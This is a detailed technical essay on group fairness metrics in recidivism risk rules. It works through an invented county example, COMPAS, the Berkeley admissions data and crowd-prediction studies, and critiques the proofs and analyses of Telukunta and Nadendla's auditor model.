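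Let f(l) be 1 if a rule labels people with features l high risk, and 0 if it does not. Once l is fixed, the group makes no difference:

P(D=1 ∣ L=l, A) = f(l) = P(D=1 ∣ L=l, B).

Every rule on L therefore satisfies conditional statistical parity given L, even the absurd rule that labels only misdemeanour defendants with 0–2 priors. Passing the test shows only that a rule used nothing outside L, so a rule can pass without using L sensibly.

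The result depends on the auditor holding fixed every feature that the rule uses. The rule "felony and 3+ priors" labels 55.6% of group A's felony defendants and 25% of group B's, so it fails the test if the auditor holds only the charge fixed. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, warn that a decision-maker can game the test by choosing which features count as legitimate. They recommend that domain experts or law officers make that choice.

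To get the overall rates, write P(l ∣ A) for the share of group A with features l, and add up the cells that the rule labels. The statistical-parity gap is

P(D=1 ∣ A) − P(D=1 ∣ B) = Σ f(l) [P(l ∣ A) − P(l ∣ B)],

where the sum runs over every l. In the order of the table, the differences in brackets are −10, −10, +5 and +15 percentage points. "Felony" picks out the second and fourth, which gives a gap of 5 points. "3+ priors" picks out the third and fourth, which gives 20 points, and "felony and 3+ priors" has only the fourth, so its gap is 15. Adding a condition on priors to the felony rule thus triples the gap, even though the new rule labels fewer people in both groups.

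A single rule can have parity if the differences for its cells happen to cancel. For every rule on L to have parity, L must be independent of group, because a rule that labels just one cell has parity only if that cell's difference is zero. In the county, L is not independent of group, and the only rules with parity are those that label nobody or everybody.

The county could still reach parity with a lottery. If it labels all felony defendants with 0–2 priors and a random two-thirds of those with 3+ priors, it labels 36.7% of each group. But then people with longer records get better treatment. Every other route to parity has a similar defect. Let f₁ to f₄ be the chances of a high-risk label in the four cells, in the order of the table. The gap can be rewritten as

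0.05(f₃ − f₁) + 0.05(f₄ − f₁) + 0.10(f₄ − f₂).

If more serious records never receive a lower chance of the label, no term is negative, so the gap is positive unless all four chances are equal. A designer in this county who respects the ordering by seriousness must therefore either label a larger share of group A than of the other group or give everyone the same chance of the label.

### Error rates and precision

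The gaps that equalised odds forbids follow the same formula, applied only to people with the same outcome y:

P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A) − P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, B) = Σ f(l) [P(l ∣ Y=y, A) − P(l ∣ Y=y, B)].

Setting y = 1 gives the gap in true positive rates, and y = 0 gives the gap in false positive rates. Of the 365 people in group A with a new arrest, 60 + 150 = 210 faced a felony charge, so the rule "felony" has a true positive rate of 57.5% there. In group B the rate is 150 of 300, or 50.0%. Among people with no new arrest, 240 of 635 in group A and 250 of 700 in group B faced a felony charge, so the false positive rates are 37.8% and 35.7%.

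These rates differ even though the two groups have equal risk within each cell. Let r(l) be the rearrest rate in cell l and p the base rate of group A. By Bayes' rule, the share of group A's rearrested people who are in cell l is r(l)·P(l ∣ A)/p. If r(l) is the same in both groups and never zero, these shares can match between groups in every cell only if P(l ∣ A) is the same multiple of P(l ∣ B) in every cell. P(l ∣ A) and P(l ∣ B) each sum to 1 over the cells, so that multiple must be 1. So every rule on L has equal true positive rates only if L is independent of group, which is the same condition as for statistical parity.

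Predictive parity compares precision, the share of labelled people who go on to a new arrest. For group A it is

Σ f(l) r(l) P(l ∣ A) / Σ f(l) P(l ∣ A),

which is an average of the cells' rearrest rates, weighted by where the group's labelled people are. "Felony" labels people with a 30% risk and people with a 60% risk. Group A has 200 of the first and 250 of the second, so its precision is 210/450, or 46.7%. Group B has 300 and 100, so its precision is 150/400, or 37.5%. A felony charge therefore predicts rearrest less well in group B, although nobody in either group is riskier than someone in the other with the same charge and priors band.

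| Rule | Group | Labelled high risk | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felony | A | 45% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| | B | 40% | 50.0% | 35.7% | 37.5% |
| | Gap | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| 3+ priors | A | 40% | 61.6% | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| | B | 20% | 36.7% | 12.9% | 55.0% |
| | Gap | 20.0 | 25.0 | 14.7 | 1.3 |
| Felony and 3+ priors | A | 25% | 41.1% | 15.7% | 60.0% |
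| | B | 10% | 20.0% | 5.7% | 60.0% |
| | Gap | 15.0 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

"Felony and 3+ priors" has exact predictive parity because it labels a single cell, where the risk is 60% in every group. "3+ priors" comes close because its two cells have similar risks, 50% and 60%. When the risk within each cell is equal across groups, the gap in precision can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest risk among the labelled cells.

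Even the rule with exact predictive parity fails sufficiency, a broader condition that Carey and Wu (2022) describe in *The Fairness Field Guide*. Sufficiency also requires the rearrest rate among people without the label to match across groups. Under this rule, 28.7% of unlabelled people in group A and 26.7% in group B have a new arrest.

### How much difference to tolerate

If an auditor demands exact equality, only the precision of "felony and 3+ priors" passes among the twelve comparisons in the table. Auditors usually allow a tolerance. Telukunta and Nadendla, for example, define "coarse" versions of statistical parity, equal opportunity and calibration, which allow groups to differ by up to δ.

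With a δ of 10 points, "felony" passes all four tests. "3+ priors" and "felony and 3+ priors" pass only on precision, though the false positive rates of the second rule differ by just 10.03 points. With a δ of 2 points, "felony" fails all four tests, and the other two rules still pass on precision. An auditor can therefore change which rule looks fairest by changing the tolerance.

The felony rule has small gaps partly because a felony charge is only weakly related to group in this county. The rule labels felony defendants with a 30% risk but not misdemeanour defendants with a 50% risk, so its small gaps don't show that it sorts defendants well by risk. Assigning labels by coin toss would leave no gap at all in the first three columns.

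Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a coin toss is one of only two ways to satisfy both of those notions exactly. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, TPR and FPR, the difference in the share labelled is

(p − q)(TPR − FPR),

where p and q are the two base rates. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the label carries no information about the outcome. In one of their examples, a bank selects mortgage applicants. A third of experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of young workers do. A classifier that selects 30% of each group satisfies both notions, but it selects 30% of the people who repay and 30% of those who do not.

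How much this conflict matters again depends on the tolerance. The county's base rates differ by 6.5 points, so a tool with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups would miss statistical parity by less than 2 points. Many auditors would accept that gap.

Auditors can also use ratios in place of differences. Carey and Wu describe a relaxed form of parity in which one group's acceptance rate must be at least 80% of the other's, to match the four-fifths rule in US discrimination law. Makhlouf and colleagues instead describe the US guideline as a limit of 20% on the difference between acceptance rates. The two readings give different verdicts on the three rules:

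| Test | Felony | 3+ priors | Felony and 3+ priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rates differ by at most 20 points | Pass (5) | Pass (20) | Pass (15) |
| Lower high-risk rate is at least 80% of the higher | Pass (89%) | Fail (50%) | Fail (40%) |
| Lower rate of avoiding the label is at least 80% of the higher | Pass (92%) | Fail (75%) | Pass (83%) |

The last two rows describe the same labels but differ because counting the people who avoid the label, instead of those who get it, changes a ratio but only reverses the sign of a difference. The direction of the ratio also matters. In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024), COMPAS passed a ratio test for Black defendants but failed statistical parity. The ratio test assumes that a positive label is an advantage, so a group with too many high-risk labels passes easily. The auditors therefore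 dropped it and suggested that a domain expert set and justify the tolerance for the remaining tests.

### What coarser bins do

Dropping a feature merges cells, and the groups can have different rearrest rates in a merged cell even if their rates were equal in each original cell. If the county ignores charge degree, the rearrest rates for people with 0–2 priors are 23.3% in group A and 23.8% in group B, and for people with 3+ priors they are 56.3% and 55.0%. If it ignores prior count, the rates are 28.2% and 25.0% for misdemeanour defendants, and 46.7% and 37.5% for felony defendants. A score based on both features is calibrated across groups, but a score based on only one is not.

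Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that calibration also typically breaks when a tool reports "low", "medium" and "high" in place of a probability, if groups have different risk distributions and the tool uses the same cut-offs for everyone. Members of any group in a higher category are still riskier on average than members of any group in a lower one. A designer can restore calibration by using different cut-offs for different groups, but then some people get a higher category than equally risky people from another group.

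Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, studied this kind of simplification in general. In their model, a rule sorts people into cells by fixing some features and leaving others open, and everyone in a cell receives the cell's average score. A person's true merit depends on the features and not on the group, just as risk does in the county. They proved that if one group is disadvantaged, simplifying creates a new incentive to use group membership.

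In the county, for example, a court that knows a defendant's cell learns nothing more about risk from knowing the group. But if the court ignores prior count, the average risk for felony defendants is 46.7% in group A and 37.5% in group B. A court that took group into account and detained people at 40% risk or above would then detain every felony defendant from group A and none from group B. Yet in both groups, felony defendants have a 60% risk if they have four priors and a 30% risk if they have none.

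The theorem requires a strong form of disadvantage, in which the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people rises as the features get better. The county does not quite meet this condition, because among defendants with 0–2 priors, the ratio of group B to group A is higher for felonies (300 to 200) than for the less risky misdemeanours (500 to 400). Ignoring charge degree therefore makes group B look slightly riskier in the 0–2 band. The incentive to use group membership remains, but it works against group B instead of group A.

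Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that for any such simple rule there is a more complex one that is at least as accurate and as equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate. They define equity as the disadvantaged group's share of favourable decisions. Suppose the county releases all 1,150 misdemeanour defendants and can also release 200 of the 850 felony defendants. It could choose those 200 in three ways.

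| How the county chooses the 200 | Released from group A | Expected rearrests |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all felony defendants | About 106 | About 85 |
| Group A's felony defendants with 0–2 priors | 200 | 60 |
| At random from all felony defendants with 0–2 priors | About 80 | 60 |

The second method improves on the first in both respects, as the theorem guarantees, but it selects people by group. The third uses the extra feature without the group. It prevents as many rearrests as the second, but releases fewer people from group A than the original lottery. The extra feature therefore improves accuracy, while the gain in equity comes from using group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow the use of group membership in their model and argue that it may be needed to repair the harm from simplifying, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal court.

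Coarser information can also make a group-fairness test easier to pass. Using the Broward records, Corbett-Davies and Goel merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave each person the average risk of the merged set. As the scores became less informative, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guessing. Such a tool would select which Black defendants to detain mostly by chance.

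Using more features doesn't solve the problem either, unless they make prediction perfect. The average of accurate risk estimates for a group equals the group's base rate, whatever features a court uses. Features only change how widely the estimates spread around that average. In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors turned their point about single cut-offs into a theorem. For almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the cut-off that best balances costs and benefits gives neither statistical parity nor equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the only exceptions are exact coincidences.

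In the diabetes example, screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans would bring both to 75%, but some Asian Americans would miss tests they should have and some white Americans would be tested unnecessarily. The case against parity is clearer here than in court, where the recorded outcome is an arrest rather than a crime.

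The choice of bins also affects how easily a rule can be audited. In the Broward file, prior counts run from 0 to 38, so exact matching on priors and charge could produce 78 cells, many of them nearly empty. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) notes that checking parity level by level may be infeasible when a legitimate feature has many levels. Even in a survey example by Makhlouf and colleagues with only 12 invented job applicants, four have no counterpart of the other sex with the same education and job experience. The survey's comparison also leaves out a matching pair, in which the model accepts the man and rejects the woman.

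An auditor who uses wider bins to get enough people per cell may find violations that do not exist. Suppose a rule labels everyone with five or more priors, and the auditor compares defendants in a "3+" bin. If half of group A's members in that bin have at least five priors, but only a quarter of group B's do, the rule labels group A's members in the bin at twice the rate of group B's, even though it treats everyone with the same number of priors alike.

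### When another feature reverses the disparity

Which group appears worse off under the felony rule depends on which features the auditor holds fixed. Overall, the rule labels 45% of group A and 40% of group B. Among people with 0–2 priors, it labels 33.3% of group A and 37.5% of group B, so the gap reverses. Among people with 3+ priors, it labels 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B. If the auditor holds both prior offences and charge degree fixed, the gap disappears.

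Simpson's paradox occurs when a disparity has the same direction in every subgroup and the opposite direction overall. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists a special case called Yule's association paradox, in which an association exists in the whole population but not within the subgroups. Any rule on L that lacks statistical parity is an example, because its gap is zero in every cell.

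The best-known case of such a reversal concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, the university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

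| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 15 points lower than men's. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and about half of the men applied there, compared with 7% of the women. This is not a full Simpson's paradox, because men had the higher rate in departments C and E.

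To summarise the six comparisons in one number, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each department. The University of Pennsylvania page weights each by its total number of applicants, which gives adjusted admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Other weights are just as easy to justify. Weighting by the number of men who applied to each department gives 45% for men and 51% for women, while weighting by the number of women gives 30% for both. The size of the gap "within departments" therefore depends on whose applications set the weights, and the same problem arises whenever an auditor averages gaps across cells of defendants.

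Many retellings add that somebody sued Berkeley over these figures. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion and concludes that the case never existed.

Even with the reversal, whether Berkeley treated women fairly depends on whether the department is a legitimate feature to hold fixed. If the university had discouraged women from applying to departments A and B, comparing applicants within departments would hide the unfairness. A causal definition of fairness still involves this choice. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) examines counterfactual fairness, a notion from Kusner and colleagues which requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same had their sex been different. The paper proves that, in a model with no hidden common causes, any process that meets this standard also has statistical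 parity. In that model, Berkeley's unequal totals would count as unfair even if every department treated men and women alike.

Adding more features may not settle which group a rule favours. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) shows that the conclusion can flip with each added factor, however many there are. An auditor who holds prior offences fixed, then also charge degree, then also age, could reach the opposite conclusion at each step. The arithmetic doesn't determine where to stop, so the auditor needs a reason for including each feature.

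The later outcome can also serve as a feature, since equalised odds is in effect conditional statistical parity with the outcome Y as the only legitimate feature. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) reports an example from a model that predicts whether clients earn more than $50,000. After adjustment by a correction method called FairDream, the model seemed to favour clients aged 29 to 37 strongly over younger ones. Among clients in the same true income class, however, the two age groups had equal chances of a positive prediction. Whether someone accepts the model would therefore depend on whether they think the income gap between young and old justifies different predictions.

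### Using a rule as its own ground truth

All the error rates above require an outcome that comes from outside the rule. If an auditor who distrusts rearrest records instead uses the rule's own verdict, F, as the true outcome, a system that copies the rule makes no errors. Provided that each group includes people with F = 1 and people with F = 0, the system's true positive rate and precision are 100% in every group, and its false positive rate is 0%. It therefore satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity whatever the features are, even if the rule uses only shoe size.

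The formal definitions in Telukunta and Nadendla have this problem. They set the outcome to y = f(x), and then define equal opportunity as equality across groups of

P[f(x) = 1 ∣ y = 1].

Under a literal reading, this probability is always 1, so every rule f satisfies the definition. Every rule also satisfies their definition of calibration, for the same reason. Their experiments on court data use rearrest within two years as the outcome, so the tests are not trivial there.

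They also prove a limit on how much a system's group fairness can worsen when it departs slightly from a rule. If the rule satisfies statistical parity to within δ, and the system's outcomes stay within ε of the rule's, then the system satisfies parity to within 2Mε + δ. Here M limits how much the share of people receiving an outcome can change when the outcomes change slightly. For yes-or-no labels, it is simpler to count disagreements. If a tool departs from the felony rule for 2% of each group, its parity gap must be within 4 points of the rule's 5-point gap, and so between 1 and 9 points. The guarantee does not show that the rule's own gap is acceptable.

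A perfect predictor of rearrest would pass the same tests, but a single arrest it didn't predict would make it imperfect, whereas a system that copies a rule cannot fail a test against that rule.

Without a trusted outcome, few of the group notions remain useful. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend statistical parity when the recorded outcome is unreliable, for instance because police patrol minority areas more heavily. Statistical parity does not use Y, so the circularity does not affect it. For example, a system that copies "felony" still labels 45% of group A and 40% of group B. Conditional statistical parity does not use Y either, but every rule based only on L passes it automatically.

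Comparing a different tool with F does provide information. Suppose the auditor's standard is "felony and 3+ priors" and the tool labels everyone charged with a felony as high risk. Among people the auditor does not consider high risk, the tool labels 200 of 750 in group A (26.7%) and 300 of 900 in group B (33.3%), so it seems harsher on group B. Measured against rearrest, the same labels have false positive rates of 37.8% in group A and 35.7% in group B, so the tool seems slightly harsher on group A.

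## A simulated auditor with a two-feature rule

An auditor who distrusts rearrest records can still compare a tool with a fair-outcome rule, as long as the rule is sound. Telukunta and Nadendla tried this in 2021 with a rule based on prior count and charge degree. They treated the rule as the private judgement of a simulated auditor and checked which group-fairness notions it satisfied in the Broward records. In 2022 they used the same rule in a formal model of auditing, the latent assessment model, and added answers from 400 real people.

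### The latent assessment model

In the model, an auditor looks at a person's features x and the system's outcome g(x). The auditor has a private rule f, which gives the outcome f(x) that the auditor considers fair. The auditor reveals only a verdict s:

s = 1 ("unfair") if d(g(x), f(x)) ≥ ε, and s = 0 ("fair") otherwise.

Here d is the distance between two outcomes and ε is the auditor's tolerance, which is also private. Suppose COMPAS gives a defendant 8 out of 10 and the auditor thinks 5 would be right. The distance is 3, so an auditor with ε = 2 objects and an auditor with ε = 4 does not. A "fair" verdict can mean that the auditor agrees with the 8 or disagrees with it by an amount within the tolerance. An "unfair" verdict doesn't show whether the auditor thinks the 8 is too high or too low.

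Telukunta and Nadendla also use the idea to screen auditors. They start from a benchmark, such as a trained expert, whose outcomes for two similar people always differ by less than δ. An employer willing to allow differences of less than δ′ can accept any auditor whose outcomes always stay within ε of the benchmark's, where ε < (δ′ − δ)/2. With δ = 1 and δ′ = 3 on a ten-point scale, ε must be below 1, so a candidate who gives whole-number scores has to agree with the benchmark every time. The employer also needs a benchmark that somebody has already judged fair.

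In their tests, the two researchers dropped the verdicts and assumed that the auditor states the preferred label directly. They therefore tested the rule f, but not the part of the model that describes how people object.

### The rules for defendants, borrowers and earners

The COMPAS rule uses two features and returns 1 (likely to reoffend) or 0 (unlikely to reoffend, the favourable outcome). It returns 1 if the person has one to three prior offences and a felony charge, or more than three prior offences and a misdemeanour charge. Everybody else gets 0.

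| Priors | Misdemeanour | Felony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 3 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom right cell gives a felony defendant with 20 priors the favourable outcome, though a felony defendant with one prior does not get it. This violates the ordering by seriousness, under which a longer record never leads to a better outcome. Adams, Baker, Cole and Diaz would all get 1, but one more prior would change Adams's label to 0. The researchers don't explain why the rule favours the longer record. It may be a mistake, but the same rule appears in both the 2021 and the 2022 versions.

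Leaving out the most serious cell, felony defendants with 3+ priors, can make a rule look fairer to groups. In the invented county of the previous section, a rule that labels only felony defendants with 0–2 priors and misdemeanour defendants with 3+ priors labels 35% of group A and 40% of group B. If the rule also labels felony defendants with 3+ priors, the figures become 60% and 50%. The gap doubles from 5 to 10 points, and group A is now labelled more often, because the two groups differ most in that cell. Whether the same thing happened in Broward depends on how records and charges are distributed there.

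The other two rules are simpler. The German credit data covers 1,000 loan applicants, each labelled a good or bad risk. The auditor approves anyone with savings above 500, a paid-up credit history and more than two years in employment. The Adult income data covers 32,561 people from a US census. The auditor predicts an income above $50,000 for anyone with a bachelor's, master's, professional or doctoral degree.

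Another COMPAS rule also uses age and returns a score from 1 to 10. Someone with no priors gets 1 for a misdemeanour and 2 for a felony, and someone with more than 24 priors gets 10. But the rule gives no score to a misdemeanour defendant with two priors, and it gives both a 7 and an 8 to a 50-year-old with ten priors.

In 2022 the researchers used this longer rule to test individual fairness. They grouped the defendants into clusters by sex, age band, race, charge degree and number of priors (0, 1–3 or more than 3). Of the 108 possible combinations, 106 occur in the data. COMPAS gave different scores to people in the same cluster, so the researchers concluded that it fails individual fairness, while the auditor's rule appears to pass. But a man with five priors can be in the same cluster as a man with thirty, and the auditor's rule also scores them differently, so it passes only if the auditor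 ignores that difference too.

### Which notions the rules met

For each yes-or-no rule, Telukunta and Nadendla report the gap between groups, which is the rate for the group they call unprivileged minus the rate for the group they call privileged. In the COMPAS data, the privileged groups are women and white defendants. The paper uses "calibration" for what the earlier sections call predictive parity.

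| Data set | Attribute | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sex | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.003 |
| COMPAS | Race | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Adult income | Sex | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adult income | Race | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| German credit | Sex | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| German credit | Age | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The researchers set no cut-off for passing. With a tolerance of 0.10, every gap passes except equal opportunity by sex in the COMPAS data. With a tolerance of 0.05, the COMPAS rule satisfies statistical parity for both attributes but predictive parity only for sex, and the credit rule fails statistical parity by age. With a tolerance of 0.01, the COMPAS rule satisfies only predictive parity by sex. The researchers say that the auditor performs poorly on equal opportunity by sex in the COMPAS data, but conclude that it satisfies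 equal opportunity in all three data sets.

The simulated auditor had no preferences about groups, although the 2022 version says it "prefers" statistical parity for COMPAS and equal opportunity or calibration for the other two data sets. The gaps follow from how the chosen features are distributed, as the county example showed, and from how many people a rule selects. The credit rule sets three conditions at once, and a rule that few applicants meet cannot produce a large gap in selection rates.

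The researchers call these functions arbitrary and "strongly believe" expert human auditors would also do well on fairness. The simulation can't support that belief, because the researchers didn't ask any experts for a rule. It shows that at least one two-feature rule has small gaps in selection rates in Broward. The researchers tested only one such rule, and moving the felony cut-off or changing an "and" to an "or" might produce quite different gaps.

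The paper is also unclear about what it compared the rule with. It reports a statistical-parity gap by race of 13 points for COMPAS and 2 points for the rule, but it names rearrest within two years, not the COMPAS score, as the output column in these tests. In ProPublica's figures, the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants differ by 12 points, while the shares with a medium or high score differ by 24. The 13-point gap therefore looks more like a difference in recorded rearrest than in the tool's labels.

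### Does a system inherit the fairness of the rule?

The central claim is that a system close to a fair auditor's rule is also fair. For statistical parity, as stated in the previous section, the limit on the system's gap is 2Mε higher than the limit on the rule's gap, where M is the upper bound on how quickly a group's rates can change with the outcomes. Telukunta and Nadendla state the same limit for equal opportunity and calibration, but say only that the proofs are similar.

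For yes-or-no labels, the claim is trivial if ε is at most 1, because g must then equal f for every person and so has the same gaps. If ε is greater than 1, the premise doesn't restrict g at all, since even a system that reverses every label stays within ε of f. The researchers recognise that binary outcomes must match exactly, but they still enter ε = 1 in the formula. This adds 2M to the bound, although two identical systems have identical gaps.

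With scores, ε can be small, but M may have to be large. Suppose the auditor scores every defendant 4, and the tool gives 5 to everyone in group A and 4 to everyone in group B. Their scores never differ by more than one point. If a score of 5 or more means high risk, the auditor labels nobody high risk, while the tool labels all of group A and none of group B high risk. A small M cannot cover this case, because the cut-off turns a one-point difference in score into a different label.

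Their empirical check does not test the claim either, because they set M from the observed differences between the rule and the system, which guarantees that the bound holds for absolute gaps. They still report a violation for COMPAS because they compare signed numbers, and a gap of −0.13 is greater than a "bound" of −0.29. The absolute gap of 0.13 is within the bound of 0.29.

Counting disagreements, as the previous section did for statistical parity, gives a usable version that extends to the other rates. Let η be the share of a group for whom g and f give different labels. Only these people can make the group's rates differ between g and f.

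- **Share labelled.** Replacing f with g adds or removes a label for at most a share η of the group, so P(g=1) differs from P(f=1) by at most η.
- **True positive rate.** In the worst case, all the disagreements concern people who are later rearrested. They then make up η/P(Y=1) of the rearrested people, which is the most the rate can move. For the false positive rate, the limit is η/P(Y=0).
- **Precision.** Let q be the precision of f, so that P(Y=1, f=1) − q·P(f=1) = 0. The precision of g differs from q by [P(Y=1, g=1) − q·P(g=1)]/P(g=1). Replacing f with g changes each of the two terms in the bracket by at most η, so precision moves by at most 2η/P(g=1).

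All the probabilities here are within one group. The limit on precision can be halved, from 2η to η. Each disagreement changes the bracket by the person's share of the group times 1 − q if they were rearrested, or times q if they were not. Neither factor exceeds 1, so the total change is at most η.

Suppose the auditor's rule in the invented county is "felony and 3+ priors". It labels 25% of group A and 10% of group B, and the tool's labels differ from the rule's for 2% of each group.

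| Rate | Limit on the change | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled | η | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| True positive rate | η/P(Y=1) | 5.5 points | 6.7 points |
| False positive rate | η/P(Y=0) | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Precision | 2η/P(g=1) | 17.4 points | 50.0 points |

The precision limits assume that the tool removes labels from the whole 2%, which makes P(g=1) as small as possible. Even the halved limits, 8.7 and 25 points, are large. The rule has a precision of exactly 60% in both groups, which is perfect predictive parity. If the tool removes the label from 20 people in group B who were not rearrested, precision in that group rises to 75%. If it adds the label to 20 people in group A who were not rearrested, precision in that group falls to 56%. With both changes, the tool and the auditor still agree on 98% of each group, but the tool's precision differs by 19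 points between the groups. The fewer people who get the label, the less the rule's predictive parity carries over to the tool.

Individual fairness carries over even less well. If Baker and Diaz are matching defendants, a disagreement about Baker but not Diaz gives them different labels. The number of disagreements only puts an upper limit on how common such pairs are.

### Four hundred people in place of the imaginary auditor

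In 2022, the researchers used answers from an earlier experiment that had a different purpose. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College wanted to know whether untrained people could predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, and published their results in 2018. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) describes how they drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in the Broward file and recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short profiles, predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was correct. One wave of participants did not see the defendants' race and another did. In each wave, 20 people judged each defendant, so each wave had 400 participants.

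Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven facts in each defendant's profile: sex, age, the charge, its degree, adult priors, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. Individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80% and averaged 62%. When Dressel and Farid took the majority answer of the 20 people who judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67.0% when the profiles omitted race and 66.5% when they included it, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

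They then fitted a simple statistical model with only two features, age and the number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives its accuracy as 67%, and Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that it performed almost identically to COMPAS in accuracy and bias. Farid was not surprised, because he thought young people with many convictions were obviously high-risk.

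Dressel and Farid's model and the imaginary auditor's rule both use prior count, but the model combines it with age and the rule combines it with charge degree. This difference is reasonable, because the model only has to predict rearrest, while a fair-outcome rule can exclude age however well age predicts rearrest. The model's success is therefore little evidence about whether prior count and charge degree are the right features for a fairness rule.

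Other researchers disputed how much the experiment showed about prediction. Bansak compared the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime with the actual rate of reoffending. The crowd was overconfident, as its shares were too often near 0% or 100%, and statistical models gave more reliable probabilities. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* argues that COMPAS is more accurate than individual people and as good as a group of 20.

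Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants and asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In the original setting, they got nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. When the outcome was rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, though the researchers had told them the base rate. Algorithms also ranked people by risk better than participants did when the profiles contained ten further facts, such as employment and substance use.

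The latent assessment model treats each person's answers as the output of a fixed private rule. Dressel and Farid's participants were learning from feedback, so their rules may have changed between the first answer and the fiftieth. The feedback was also about rearrest, and nobody had asked them which label would be fair. Someone can believe that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think it unfair to label him high risk because of his age. The 2022 analysis treats the participants' predictions as judgements of fairness.

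### What the models learned from the answers

The two researchers first counted how many participants met each group fairness notion as the tolerance rose from 0 to 0.1. Few met any notion at 0, and more did as the tolerance increased, for both race and sex. More participants met statistical parity than equal opportunity or calibration, which the researchers took as a clear preference for statistical parity.

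With 50 profiles per person, chance alone produces much of this pattern. If a set contains 25 people from each of two groups and a participant labels them by tossing a coin, the groups will get each label equally often only 11% of the time, and their rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points 48% of the time. Equal opportunity is even harder to meet by chance because it uses only the defendants who were rearrested. If each group has 12 of them, a single answer changes that group's rate by 8 points.

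They also checked whether participants gave the same answer to everyone in a cluster of similar profiles. No participant did so in every cluster, but most did in 80% to 90% of them. That may overstate their consistency, since 50 profiles spread over so many possible clusters will leave many clusters with only one profile.

Next, the researchers tried to predict each participant's answers with three standard methods: logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. Logistic regression did best, predicting the answers of 249 of the 400 participants with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers then classified these participants by the notion their answers satisfied.

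| Notion satisfied | By sex | By race |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 5.75% | 0% |
| Equalised odds | 2.25% | 0% |
| Calibration | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| None of these | 64.5% | 90.5% |

They describe these as shares of the 249, but the percentages give whole numbers of people only if the total is 400 (27.5% of 400 is 110). Calibration was the most common of the three notions, but most participants satisfied none, so they are wrong to write that the majority preferred it. The earlier count put statistical parity ahead, so the two analyses differ on which notion people "prefer".

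An accuracy of 80% is also too low for conclusions about group fairness. If a fitted model differs from a participant's answers for 20% of each group, its share of high-risk labels can be wrong by 20 points. With a rearrest rate of 48%, as in this sample, its true positive rate can be wrong by 42 points. The same problem applies to inferring COMPAS's fairness from the crowd's. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that participants and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. With 31% disagreement, even if the crowd treated groups perfectly equally, that would guarantee almost nothing about how COMPAS treats them.

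The 2022 work also includes a theorem about how many answers are enough to learn a private rule. The theorem combines three estimates, each of which may fail. Their chances of failure should add up to no more than δ, the overall chance of failure that the user accepts. The printed condition lets them add up to almost 2 + δ, so each estimate could fail 60% of the time and the theorem's guarantee would still apply.

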